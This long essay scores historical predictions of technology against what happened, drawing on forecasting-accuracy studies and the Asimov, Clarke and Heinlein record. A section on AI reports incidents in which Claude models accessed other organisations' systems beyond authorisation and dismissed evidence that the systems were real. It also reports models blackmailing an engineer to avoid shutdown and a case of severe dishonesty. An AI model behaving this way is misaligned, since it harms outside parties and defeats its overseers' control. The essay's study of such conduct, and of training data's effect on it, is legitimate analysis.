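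Physical skill is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot in "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (November 2026), and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but do better when they supervise a separate controller already trained to move the robot.

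Robots with specialised training have improved quickly. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of everyday tasks that robots completed within months. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but robots learned both using only cameras, from hundreds of demonstrations by people operating them remotely. Čapek still got the order wrong, because he imagined robots doing manual work everywhere, whereas AI systems could write essays and prove theorems before a robot could reliably do the housework.

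### Revolt or literal obedience

In 2026 AI systems caused trouble for people who had nothing to do with them, so the stories can be compared with what real systems did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

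Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. The models kept trying to finish the exercise even when this could do harm, and they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems around them were real, or to interpret it in whatever way let them continue.

The three incidents that Anthropic studied closely differed in severity:

- **Claude Mythos 5** repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.
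- **Claude Opus 4.7** wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that hinted that nobody had authorised this.
- **An internal research model** stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real. In most replays it carried on.

The models' behavior in this exercise looks much more like Wiener's machine than Čapek's revolt. Čapek's robots act together, reject their work and want to rule. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what they had done. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, the kind of omission Wiener had warned about.

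The match with Wiener is imperfect. The magic in his tales grants a wish without regard to what the wisher meant, whereas Mythos 5 had evidence that something was wrong and explained it away. It acted more like a person who badly wants to finish a job, and none of the earlier writers gave this behavior much attention.

The evidence also has limits, because Anthropic assessed its own models and relied heavily on their written reasoning, which can leave things out. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because it had taken the models' statements about a simulation at face value. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate. The assessment omits a separate incident, reported by UK government testers, in which Mythos 5 showed what Anthropic later called "a severe form of dishonesty", though lying to complete a task is different from rebelling against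 it.

Asimov expected manufacturers to build in rules that a robot could not break, with self-protection ranked last. Developers now write rules for their models, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution, but models mostly learn these rules through training, which makes good behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. In one test with a fictional scenario, some models blackmailed an engineer after learning that he was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair. One model reasoned that it could not serve its assigned goal if it no longer existed.

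The table gives scores for the four writers who described a machine in some detail. It omits Wiener and Good, who wrote mainly about what such a machine would do.

| | Butler | Čapek | Asimov | Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Half | Right | Right | Right |
| Form | Wrong | Wrong | Half | Right |
| Main use | Wrong | Half | Half | Half |
| Social effects | Half | Wrong | Half | Half |
| Total | 1 | 1½ | 2½ | 3 |

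Turing's full point for form is generous, since he underestimated the memory and the amount of text a machine would need. He gets only half a point for main use because he treated conversation as a test and hardly discussed what people would want from it. For social effects, Butler gets half a point because he imagined dependence on machines, and Asimov gets half a point because he imagined public fear of robots and rules to govern them. The marks for social effects could still change, since the period all four writers were describing may not be over.

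### Do stories about AI change AI?

Stories about AI could influence real AI more directly than Wells's novel influenced Szilard, because developers train language models on text that includes many stories about dangerous AI. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes how a model, which continues text by following learned patterns, might act like a scheming machine if its situation resembles a story about one.

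In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and then 50 billion more. The models differed only in the AI-related text in their training data. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved well.

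The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between good and bad behaviour by an AI. The table shows how often they chose the bad option. The last column shows the results for the first set of questions when repeated after all the models had been further trained as assistants in the same way, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Situations in the documents | Other situations | First set after further training |
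|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it lasted. Documents about badly behaved AI had a smaller effect, and strangely, the model trained on them did better after further training than the one trained on ordinary text. But when the researchers added these documents only at the very end of the initial training, the rate rose to 74%, and it was still 43% after the further training.

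Tice and colleagues also tried long stories about good AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but on their own these worked far less well than short documents about the situations in the test. They suggest this may be because stories spend many words on plot and scenery, or because the small models could not apply the stories' lessons to high-stakes choices. The experiment used one training run per version and simple two-way choices, so it cannot show how a large model would act in practice.

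OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested some of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems. On the original questions, they scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic tests, in which the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On some tests, training on documents about badly behaved AI led to better behaviour, perhaps because it made the model more alert to the issue.

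Anthropic had better results with different material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI. This cut the rate of blackmail in the fictional test from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations unrelated to blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through later training by trial and error.

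These results do not directly contradict OpenAI's. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and explained its reasons for acting, and Anthropic's later training aimed at harmless behaviour. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the blackmail came mainly from internet text about evil, self-preserving AI. The experiments support the weaker claim that adding good examples can help, but Anthropic did not remove the dark stories to see whether the blackmail stopped. Tice and colleagues did remove text, but it included most writing about AI, not just fiction.

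The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more than stories. The group wrote the scenario "AI 2027", so it has an interest in the answer. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on invented documents saying that Claude often cheated on tasks then cheated more than a model trained on documents saying the opposite. Even simple further training removed most of the effect. The group also argues that one more story makes little difference among thousands, and that developers could filter out harmful ones.

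The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support. If stories were the main influence on how models behave, misbehaving models should resemble the rebellious robots of popular fiction. The blackmail test did produce something like that, but its scenario was written like a thriller. In the security exercises, the models behaved more like the machine in Wiener's article, which far fewer people have written about.

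## Counts of many predictions and how often they were right

People later built the technology in all seven cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often predictions fail. That requires checking past predictions against what happened, as Pool did for the telephone.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. This standard is generous because it sets no deadline for predictions still in process. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field was not related to it at all. People who predicted that things would stay the same did about as well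 as people who predicted change.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate the whole list. The scale ran from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

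About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. Albright divided the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but no more than half were right in any other field, including health, materials, transport and aerospace. The panel's highest-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication, satellite broadcasts to homes and "pervasive business use of computers". Its lowest-rated forecast was human hibernation for months or years, and the second lowest was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

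Kahn and Wiener may have understood computing less well than the 80% implies. The word "pervasive" has no numerical threshold, and by 1967 businesses had been buying computers for more than a decade. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely the same 100 innovations were, so it is hard to tell which forecasts were difficult.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind the list. That could mean only that they thought most of the innovations had a good chance, but Muehlhauser infers more confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they considered everything on the main list likelier than everything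 on the second, they gave each of the 100 innovations a chance of more than 83%. They should then have expected at least 83 of them to happen, nearly twice as many as the panel found.

### Forecasts from governments and institutes

Open Philanthropy, the American grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser worked, then paid for a larger study. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, mostly by governments and international bodies. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts clear enough to check and could establish what had happened for 435 of them.

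A forecast counted as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts were right, or 35%. The rate was 37% for technology forecasts, 41% for population forecasts, and 19% for economic forecasts (17 of 91). Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten years ahead.

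Mullins also compared the main methods that the forecasters had used.

| Method | Right | Checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends by judgement | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 61 | 16% |

The accuracy of each method is hard to separate from the accuracy of the documents that used it. One NASA report supplied all 37 forecasts in the second row, and nearly all those in the last row came from RAND's 1964 survey of experts, which had no entry for general-purpose computing. The last row therefore reflects the accuracy of RAND's panels more than that of experts in general.

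Mullins compared these rates with random guessing. If a guesser picks any date from 1 to 36 years ahead, and the event can happen at any time within 59 years, the guess will be right about 21% of the time. Mullins concluded that every method did better than this, but the statistical test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing. The first four methods in the table convincingly beat 21%. RAND's experts scored below it, but the sample is too small to show whether they were worse than a guesser or about as good. The comparison also favours the guesser, because it assumes that every predicted event happens within 59 years.

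### Three science fiction writers in their own voices

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserved any attention. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right.

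Arb used only the three writers' nonfiction, so Sidney's point that a poet affirms nothing does not apply. It gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. Its researchers marked each prediction they found as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient idea with no trend behind it. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky's tables cover predictions made for at least 30 years ahead.

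The 1964 New York World's Fair, where AT&T showed its Picturephone, inspired one of the best-known texts in the collection, *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964), which described for readers of The New York Times what a visitor might see fifty years later. Asimov correctly predicted that people would read documents and look at photographs on their telephone screens, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. io9's *50 years ago, Isaac Asimov predicted what 2014 would look like* praises his forecast that robots would exist but "neither be common nor very good". He was wrong about vehicles that float a foot or two above the ground, and about a life-size ballet in a revolving transparent cube being a popular exhibit at a 2014 World's Fair, which was not held.

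Scientific American's *Asimov’s Predictions from 1964* (2014) found a third group, of things engineers could make by 2014 but few people wanted. Asimov expected moving pavements in city centres, glowing wall panels in place of windows, and imitation steak made from yeast and algae. Whether such a prediction is right depends on whether the forecaster claimed that something would exist or that people would use it. By Mullins's rules, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 is right, because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace is wrong. Asimov was completely wrong in his main prediction about society, that by 2014 machines would have taken over so much work that people would suffer badly from boredom.

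Karnofsky's tables give each writer's results for all predictions and for those about what technology would be able to do. The middle column below, which does not appear in the article, is the first set minus the second, leaving the predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. All the figures leave out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses.

| | Technology | Economy or culture | All |
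|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Total | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 171 of 389 (44%) |

The three writers were right about technology 51% of the time and about the economy or culture 35% of the time. Clarke's predictions make up 71% of the data, so the totals mostly reflect his record, but all three writers did worse outside technology. The gap is wider for Asimov and Heinlein alone, who together were right in 25 of 49 predictions about technology (51%) and 17 of 63 about the economy or culture (27%). Wise had found the same difference in other people's predictions from an earlier period.

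The middle column covers more than social effects. In Arb's spreadsheet for Clarke, the technology and economy category includes Clarke's 1986 prediction that everyday passengers would fly at twice the speed of sound by 2019. Concorde had already carried passengers at that speed for ten years, so the prediction was about whether ordinary people could afford it. Many predictions in this column are likewise about who will use a device and at what price, which belongs to form and main use as much as to social effects.

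### An electronic brain for air traffic

All these percentages depend on how people interpreted the predictions. Around 1950, Heinlein predicted that by 2000 a continent-wide radar network run by "a multiple electronic 'brain'" would control all aircraft. Arb at first marked this as right, apparently because of autopilots and a US Air Force airborne command post.

A reader objected in a comment on Karnofsky's article that Heinlein had meant central computers actively flying the planes. Arb's data collector agreed that the grade was wrong and changed it to ambiguous, explaining that the team had already noticed the mistake but corrected it in the wrong copy of the data. The reader still considered the prediction a complete miss, as did John C. Wright, who had regraded Heinlein's list in *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*.

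Heinlein's prediction of automated air traffic control was probably wrong. He wrote in 1980 that a totally automated system "ought to be built", and that computers should handle all routine take-offs and landings, so he evidently meant full automation and knew it did not exist yet. In 2000 human controllers were still directing air traffic by talking to pilots.

Changing one mark has little effect on the totals. If Heinlein's technology score includes this prediction as right, counting it as wrong would lower the score from 14 of 34 to 13 of 34. Consistently generous marking would matter more, and Arb's spreadsheet contains some generous marks. In 1960 Clarke wrote that "we may one day have machines" that would build solid objects from the atoms up. Arb marked this as right and labelled it "3D printing", although ordinary 3D printers lay down melted plastic, not atoms. Arb also gave Clarke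 full credit for saying in 1986 that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, though the marker noted that the statement was "almost too vague to mean anything".

Splitting a prediction into parts can also change the score. Clarke wrote one sentence listing jobs that the descendants of factory robots would be doing by 2019. Arb split it into at least five predictions and marked four as right: undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and inspectors of nuclear power plants. It marked "cybernetic companions" as wrong. These predictions all came from one idea, that robots would move into new kinds of work, so the 389 predictions are not all independent tests.

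Machines might score predictions more cheaply and consistently than people. Spicer (2025), in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, gave language models an article that Asimov had written for the Toronto Star and asked them to find and score the predictions. Arb's staff had found 14. In a typical run, the model found ten of them and gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, which it may have excluded as unrelated to technology, and it had probably merged the other two with similar predictions about space.

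The test was small and used a text with unusually explicit predictions. Spicer also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is not independent evidence that Arb was right. The number of predictions found in the same article also varied between runs, from 12 to 17 with OpenAI's o1 and from 6 to 17 with the older GPT-4o. Automatic scoring would still leave most of the work, because collecting the texts took about five of the eight weeks Arb spent on the project.

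### Is half right good or bad?

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers together were perhaps "mediocre" but not "hopeless". Asimov impressed him most, because his predictions were detailed and far from obvious. Heinlein's record looked bad, especially on difficult predictions. Of the predictions Arb rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17.

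The engineer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions strictly as written. Of those with enough checkable predictions to score, none was right more than about 10% of the time, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time. Karnofsky described Kurzweil's record as between "mediocre" and "fine", based on two earlier projects in which volunteers rated predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Of the predictions for 2009, the volunteers rated about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, they rated almost three times as many false as true.

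The counts disagree partly because they cover different people. The futurists Luu scored often applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. Asimov and Clarke did better than this group even on a stricter reading.

Another part of the difference between Karnofsky's and Luu's scores comes from how they marked near misses. Karnofsky left them out of his percentages, along with ambiguous predictions, whereas Luu counted them as wrong. Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions into one category, which holds 69 of the three writers' predictions. Counting all 69 as wrong would lower the overall rate from 171 of 389 (44%) to 171 of 458 (37%). The rate for technology would fall from 51% to 42%, but would still be higher than the rate for the economy or culture, which would fall from 35% to 31%.

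Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what such a record is useful for. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He thinks forecasts with an even chance of being right would justify taking that possibility seriously, and he expects modern forecasters to do better than the Big Three because they gather evidence, survey experts and state probabilities. Luu replies that a careful method adds little if its most important number is a guess. A commenter on Karnofsky's article also objected that institutions may do worse than science fiction writers because institutions try to look respectable.

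Mullins's results give the critics some support. The 16 documents drew on staff, data and models, but 35% of their forecasts were right, compared with 44% for three writers who mostly gave no reasons. The comparison is rough, because Mullins required the date to be nearly right and Arb often had to supply a date. But it provides no evidence that more effort alone produces much better forecasts.

Karnofsky's way of choosing the writers may also have favoured them. Another commenter suggested that science fiction writers are more likely to become classics if their futures still look sensible decades later. If so, picking the three most famous brings back some of the selection effect Karnofsky was trying to avoid. Asimov was also already well known as a commentator on the future, so he is a poor stand-in for an ordinary thoughtful person.

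### Where the space colonies went

Spaceflight is the clearest example of what the seven cases leave out. All three writers expected people to travel and live in space, and they understood the engineering well. In 1950 Clarke correctly estimated that rocket exhaust could reach 4 to 4.5 kilometres a second, and he predicted that unmanned machines with television equipment would explore the planets first.

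They were much less accurate about what people would do with the rockets:

| Who | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke, 1949 | Robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983 | Two landers had worked there for any length of time |
| Heinlein, about 1950 | Frail old people retire to the Moon | Nobody has lived there |
| Asimov, 1964 | Colonies on the Moon by 2014 | None |
| U.S. News, 1967 | Astronauts on Mars by 2000 | Nobody has gone |
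| Clarke, 1986 | Space medicine is the most elite training for doctors in 2019 | It remained a small speciality |

The U.S. News prediction comes from Smithsonian magazine's *What Isaac Asimov Thought 2014 Would Look Like*, which reports that U.S. News also expected scientists to control the weather. In the list that Gizmodo reprints, Heinlein predicted a telephone small enough for a handbag and, a few lines later, intelligent life on Mars. A reader looking for the history of the mobile phone would find the telephone prediction and have no reason to mention the one about Mars.

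A prediction about space can look right or wrong depending on how much of its context a reader considers. Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Sputnik went up in 1957 and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, so the sentence looks excellent on its own. Arb marked it as wrong because it comes from a passage in which a woman tells her relatives about the pleasures of living on the Moon, and Heinlein was clearly thinking of travel for ordinary people. If spaceflight had been one of the seven cases, the Moon landing would probably have been the invention to explain, and retirement homes on the Moon would have been a detail he got wrong.

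This also explains why nearly every vision in the seven cases scored full marks for function. Each case began with a device that exists, and readers looked for older texts describing something with the same function. Texts about Moon colonies or human hibernation never enter such a comparison, because no real invention matches them.

Mullins's data give a rough idea of how many predictions disappear in this way. The statistical analysis covered 423 forecasts, after leaving out 12 whose dates were extremely wrong. For 187 of them, or 44%, the team recorded no date when the event happened. Some of these were forecasts of population or output that missed their figures, rather than forecasts of inventions. The share was higher among the experts' forecasts, almost all from RAND's survey, at 39 of 58, or 67%.

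The 19 events that did happen came on average about six years earlier than RAND's panels had predicted, but the panels were too hopeful about the many that did not happen. Mullins found that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but that finding covers only events that happened. Scientific American concluded from Asimov's essay that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the magazine counts colonies on the Moon as late, while Mullins's count excludes them.

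## What the cases share and where they differ

Counts of old predictions measure how often people were right, but the seven cases are more useful for learning why people went wrong, because the writers' reasoning often survives along with their guesses. For each case, the table uses the earliest imagined machine that was scored.

| Case | Function | Form | Main use | Social effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
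| Talking books (Cyrano, 1657) | Right: a book for the ears | Partly right: pocket-sized, but clockwork | Right: listening to books anywhere | Wrong: the young did not overtake the old |
| Telegraph (magnetic needles, 1558) | Right: instant messages | Wrong: no wire, current or company | Wrong: friends and lovers, not trade | Wrong: nobody considered any |
| Videophone (du Maurier, 1878) | Right: sight with sound | Partly right: a big screen, but fixed to a wall | Right: family calls | Wrong: one contented household |
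| Flying machines (Lana, 1670) | Right: travel by air | Wrong: globes emptied of air | Partly right: travel, but mostly raids | Partly right: cities attacked, but governments survived |
| Atomic bombs (Wells, 1914) | Right: a few bombs ruin a city | Partly right: energy from atoms, but released over weeks | Partly right: dropped in war, but since 1945 only a threat | Wrong: a world republic |
| Computers (Bush, 1945) | Right: finds and links documents | Partly right: screens on a desk, but microfilm | Partly right: reference, but no entertainment | Partly right: linked encyclopedias, but only professionals use them |
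| Thinking machines (Butler, 1863) | Partly right: machines that surpass people, but no clear task | Wrong: they evolve like animals | Wrong: they keep people as livestock | Partly right: dependence, but no takeover so far |

The seven cases contain nineteen imagined machines, from Cyrano's book to Turing's child machine. If each "partly right" counts as half a point, the predictions score 18½ out of 19 for function, 11½ for main use, 6½ for form and 6 for social effects. No writer earned a full point for social effects, and only Turing earned one for form.

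The selection effect explains much of the score for function, since each case began with a device that exists. The score for form is more surprising, because Wise and Arb Research both found that predictions about technology did better than predictions about its effects. But Arb's technology category covered what machines would be able to do, which is mostly function. When the nineteen writers described how a machine would work, who would own it and what it would be like, they did about as badly as they did on society.

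Writers who got a technology's form right also seem to have been little better at predicting its social effects. Eight of the twelve whose form was at least partly right earned some credit for social effects, as did four of the seven whose form was wrong, but the difference is too small to be meaningful in a group of nineteen. Lana foresaw the danger to cities even though his flying ship could not have worked, while Cyrano came much closer to the real device and was wrong about its effects. Lana could infer the danger just by assuming that a ship could fly, but Cyrano's prediction required a theory of how people learn.

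### One machine changed and everything else the same

A common explanation for these errors is that writers change one machine and leave the rest of society alone. Evans complains that 1950s science fiction shows 1950s society with robots added, and that its passengers queue to buy paper tickets for interstellar liners. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* mentions galactic empires that have the social customs of Eisenhower's America and heroes who still smoke.

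Two of the cases fit this well. In Leinster's story, every family has something like the internet in the living room, but the wives still phone the butcher. Rubery, in *The audiobook's evolution from the analog era to AI*, describes an 1878 newspaper illustration in which a phonograph on the dinner table reads to a family. The machine has taken over the father's job of reading aloud, so he smokes a cigar while his wife knits.

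Unlike Leinster, Wells imagined large social changes in *The World Set Free*, where atomic energy puts millions out of work and brings down governments, and he scored lower than Leinster on social effects. Forster rebuilt all of human life around his Machine and wrongly expected people to lose the wish to meet. Assuming that society will stay the same is often sensible. Westfahl (2009), a science fiction critic, suggests comparing yesterday with a day a century earlier. On both days, people slept in beds, ate meals at a table and spent most of their time talking and working with others. Leinster correctly expected that families would still eat dinner, but wrongly expected that women would stay at home to cook it. He could not have worked out which habit would last from the logic, his fictional home computer, alone.

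### Old models and the wrong questions

People usually describe a new device by comparing it to one they know. Westfahl calls the resulting error the fallacy of analogy, and gives the example of *The Jetsons*, a cartoon in which families commute in private aircraft past floating road signs and flying traffic police, although flying is much harder to learn than driving. Arthur C. Clarke foresaw something like email in 1962, but he called it "an orbital post office", with robots handling the messages to keep them private (quoted in Rough Type's *Don’t say you weren’t warned*).

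Edison used office correspondence as his model for the phonograph. Historical Voices' *Introduction to Early Voices* credits local sales companies with discovering the market for recorded entertainment, and claims that the big manufacturers had not anticipated it. This is unfair to Edison, who did mention music, although he ranked it low. The telephone companies made a similar mistake. According to Gooday's *Taking Apart the ‘Roads Ahead’* (1998), they first sold the telephone to businessmen as a talking telegraph, and were annoyed when women used it for conversation, until they realised how profitable this was.

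But Cyrano and Bush also worked from old models, the book and the private library, and were fairly accurate. An old model helps if people want the new device for the same purpose, as with recorded books, and misleads if they mostly want it for something else, as with the phonograph.

Evans thinks the old model does the most damage earlier, when it determines which questions people ask. He argues that forecasters mostly make predictions about the wrong things. In a 1990 report, TeleGeography, which studies telephone networks, correctly predicted that homes would have computers that sent data across borders through a network. It therefore expected more international calls on the telephone system and considered how state telephone monopolies should charge each other for them. International calls now travel over the internet.

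AT&T's Picturephone fits Evans's argument closely. The company asked how many people would buy a videophone, but video calling spread through devices people had bought for other reasons. The British air planners of the 1930s do not fit, because they asked the right question, about casualties, but got the answer wrong.

### Replacement and addition

Uzanne's Bibliophile expected recordings to destroy printing, and the people in Forster's story gave up meeting in person for pictures on a plate. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, call this habit of announcing the end of things "endism". They checked one popular prediction of this kind, that computers and the internet would let people leave their employers and work for themselves. The number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first fall over a five-year period since 1960.

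A new technology can increase demand for the old one. Supporters and opponents of the railways both expected trains to make horses unnecessary. But people needed horses to get goods to the station, and the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*.

Westfahl overstates this when he claims that people never abandon an old method. He counts stone tablets as still in use because we have tombstones, but by that standard almost nothing has ever been replaced. Horses disappeared from most streets once cars and lorries could make the whole journey. Radio replaced the Hungarian telephone newspaper, and aeroplanes replaced airships like those Kipling and Wells imagined. It is reasonable to predict that a new device will replace an old one if it does everything people valued in its predecessor, which recordings could not do for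 printed books.

### Cost and mass ownership

Novelists can ignore what their inventions would cost, as Robida and Forster did when they gave whole societies screens. Westfahl points out that engineers could already build a domed city with moving pavements, but a mayor would have to raise taxes to pay for it. AT&T knew its costs and still badly overestimated how many people would pay for a Picturephone.

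Forecasts about atomic energy were further off. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer promised uranium power for every house and a reactor the size of a typewriter for every car. Brown and Duguid quote his view that the remaining obstacles were "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, but it had about 100. Cost was one reason, along with technical problems, public protest and regulation.

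In computing, Licklider and Greenberger made the opposite mistake and assumed that computers would stay expensive. Costs were already falling steadily by 1967, and Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* gives this as the reason Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were so much better in computing than in other fields. A forecaster could tell from this trend alone that businesses would use computers everywhere, but foreseeing the personal computer also required guessing that small machines would become better value than large ones.

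### Plots and morals

Stories need conflict, and a forecaster who says life will go on much as before gets little attention. Westfahl calls this preference for sudden, striking change the fallacy of drama. Čapek's robots spare only one man, Forster's Machine breaks down with everybody inside it, and Wells's leaders establish a world republic in a mountain meadow. These endings convey the moral of each story and are the parts that least resemble what has happened so far.

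The demands of a story can also produce a correct prediction by accident. In Scientific American's *Science Fiction*, a writer recalls writing a story about a research centre that releases false ideas and tracks them through the internet and the news. The centre released only false ideas because mixing in true ones would have complicated its experiment. The writer meant the story as a parody of popular culture, but it now reads like a forecast of fake news.

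People who were not writing fiction made equally dramatic errors, such as Buchanan's hope for perpetual peace and British officials' plans for mass panic. Arb Research scored only nonfiction and still found a gap between predictions of technology and predictions of its effects, so the gap does not depend on having a plot, though a moral may still contribute to it. The Christian Science Monitor's *The history of `futurism,' and the future of space*, a review of a 1986 collection of historical essays, describes a recurring American hope that X-rays, electric light or nuclear power would transform life completely and painlessly.

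### Clarke's two failures

In a 1962 book excerpted in the blog post *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke described two errors made by people who call an invention impossible. A *failure of nerve* occurs when a forecaster has the necessary facts but refuses to accept what they imply. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, argued that flying machines were impossible even though the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. A *failure of imagination* occurs when the decisive fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow for it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever learn what the stars were made of. Astronomers later did so with the spectroscope, which let them identify chemical elements from the stars' light.

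Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in 1933 was a failure of imagination in Clarke's sense, since nobody had discovered fission. Clarke adds that no scientist could have predicted the atomic bomb. Szilard's 1934 patent comes close to refuting this, because it described a chain reaction and a critical mass more than four years before fission was known. Aiken's remark in 1955 that the same machine could hardly both solve equations and prepare shop bills was closer to a failure of nerve, because Turing's proof was nineteen years old by then and businesses were already buying computers.

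In an article written around 1970, Clarke recounted how the chief engineer of the British Post Office supposedly said that Britain did not need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. Clarke called this a failure of imagination, but the telephone did not depend on any undiscovered science. The engineer misjudged what people would do with a device that already worked, as Edison did with the phonograph. Neither of Clarke's original definitions covers that kind of mistake.

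The definitions also leave out people who predict too much. In the same article, Clarke thought ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001 and large cities would slowly die out because people could work from home. But critics of such enthusiasm can fail in Clarke's original sense. Brown and Duguid were right to mock the nuclear car, but in the same essay they mocked computer language processing as forever around the next corner, and language models now write fluently.

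### Why effects are harder to foresee than functions

A device's function is to satisfy a wish that one person can have alone, and many such wishes have changed little in centuries. People wanted to hear from absent friends in 1558, as they do now, so della Porta did not need special insight into the future to imagine a device for it. A device's effects depend on what a great many people do with it, and each person's choice changes the situation for the others.

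Asimov made this point about cars in a 1965 essay. According to *Asimov on science fiction*, a forum post about the essay, he wrote that "the important prediction is not the automobile, but the parking problem". He imagined an 1880 story called "Crunch!" whose hero spends all day looking for somewhere to park. The owner of the only car in a city can park anywhere, so the problem exists only because other people have cars too.

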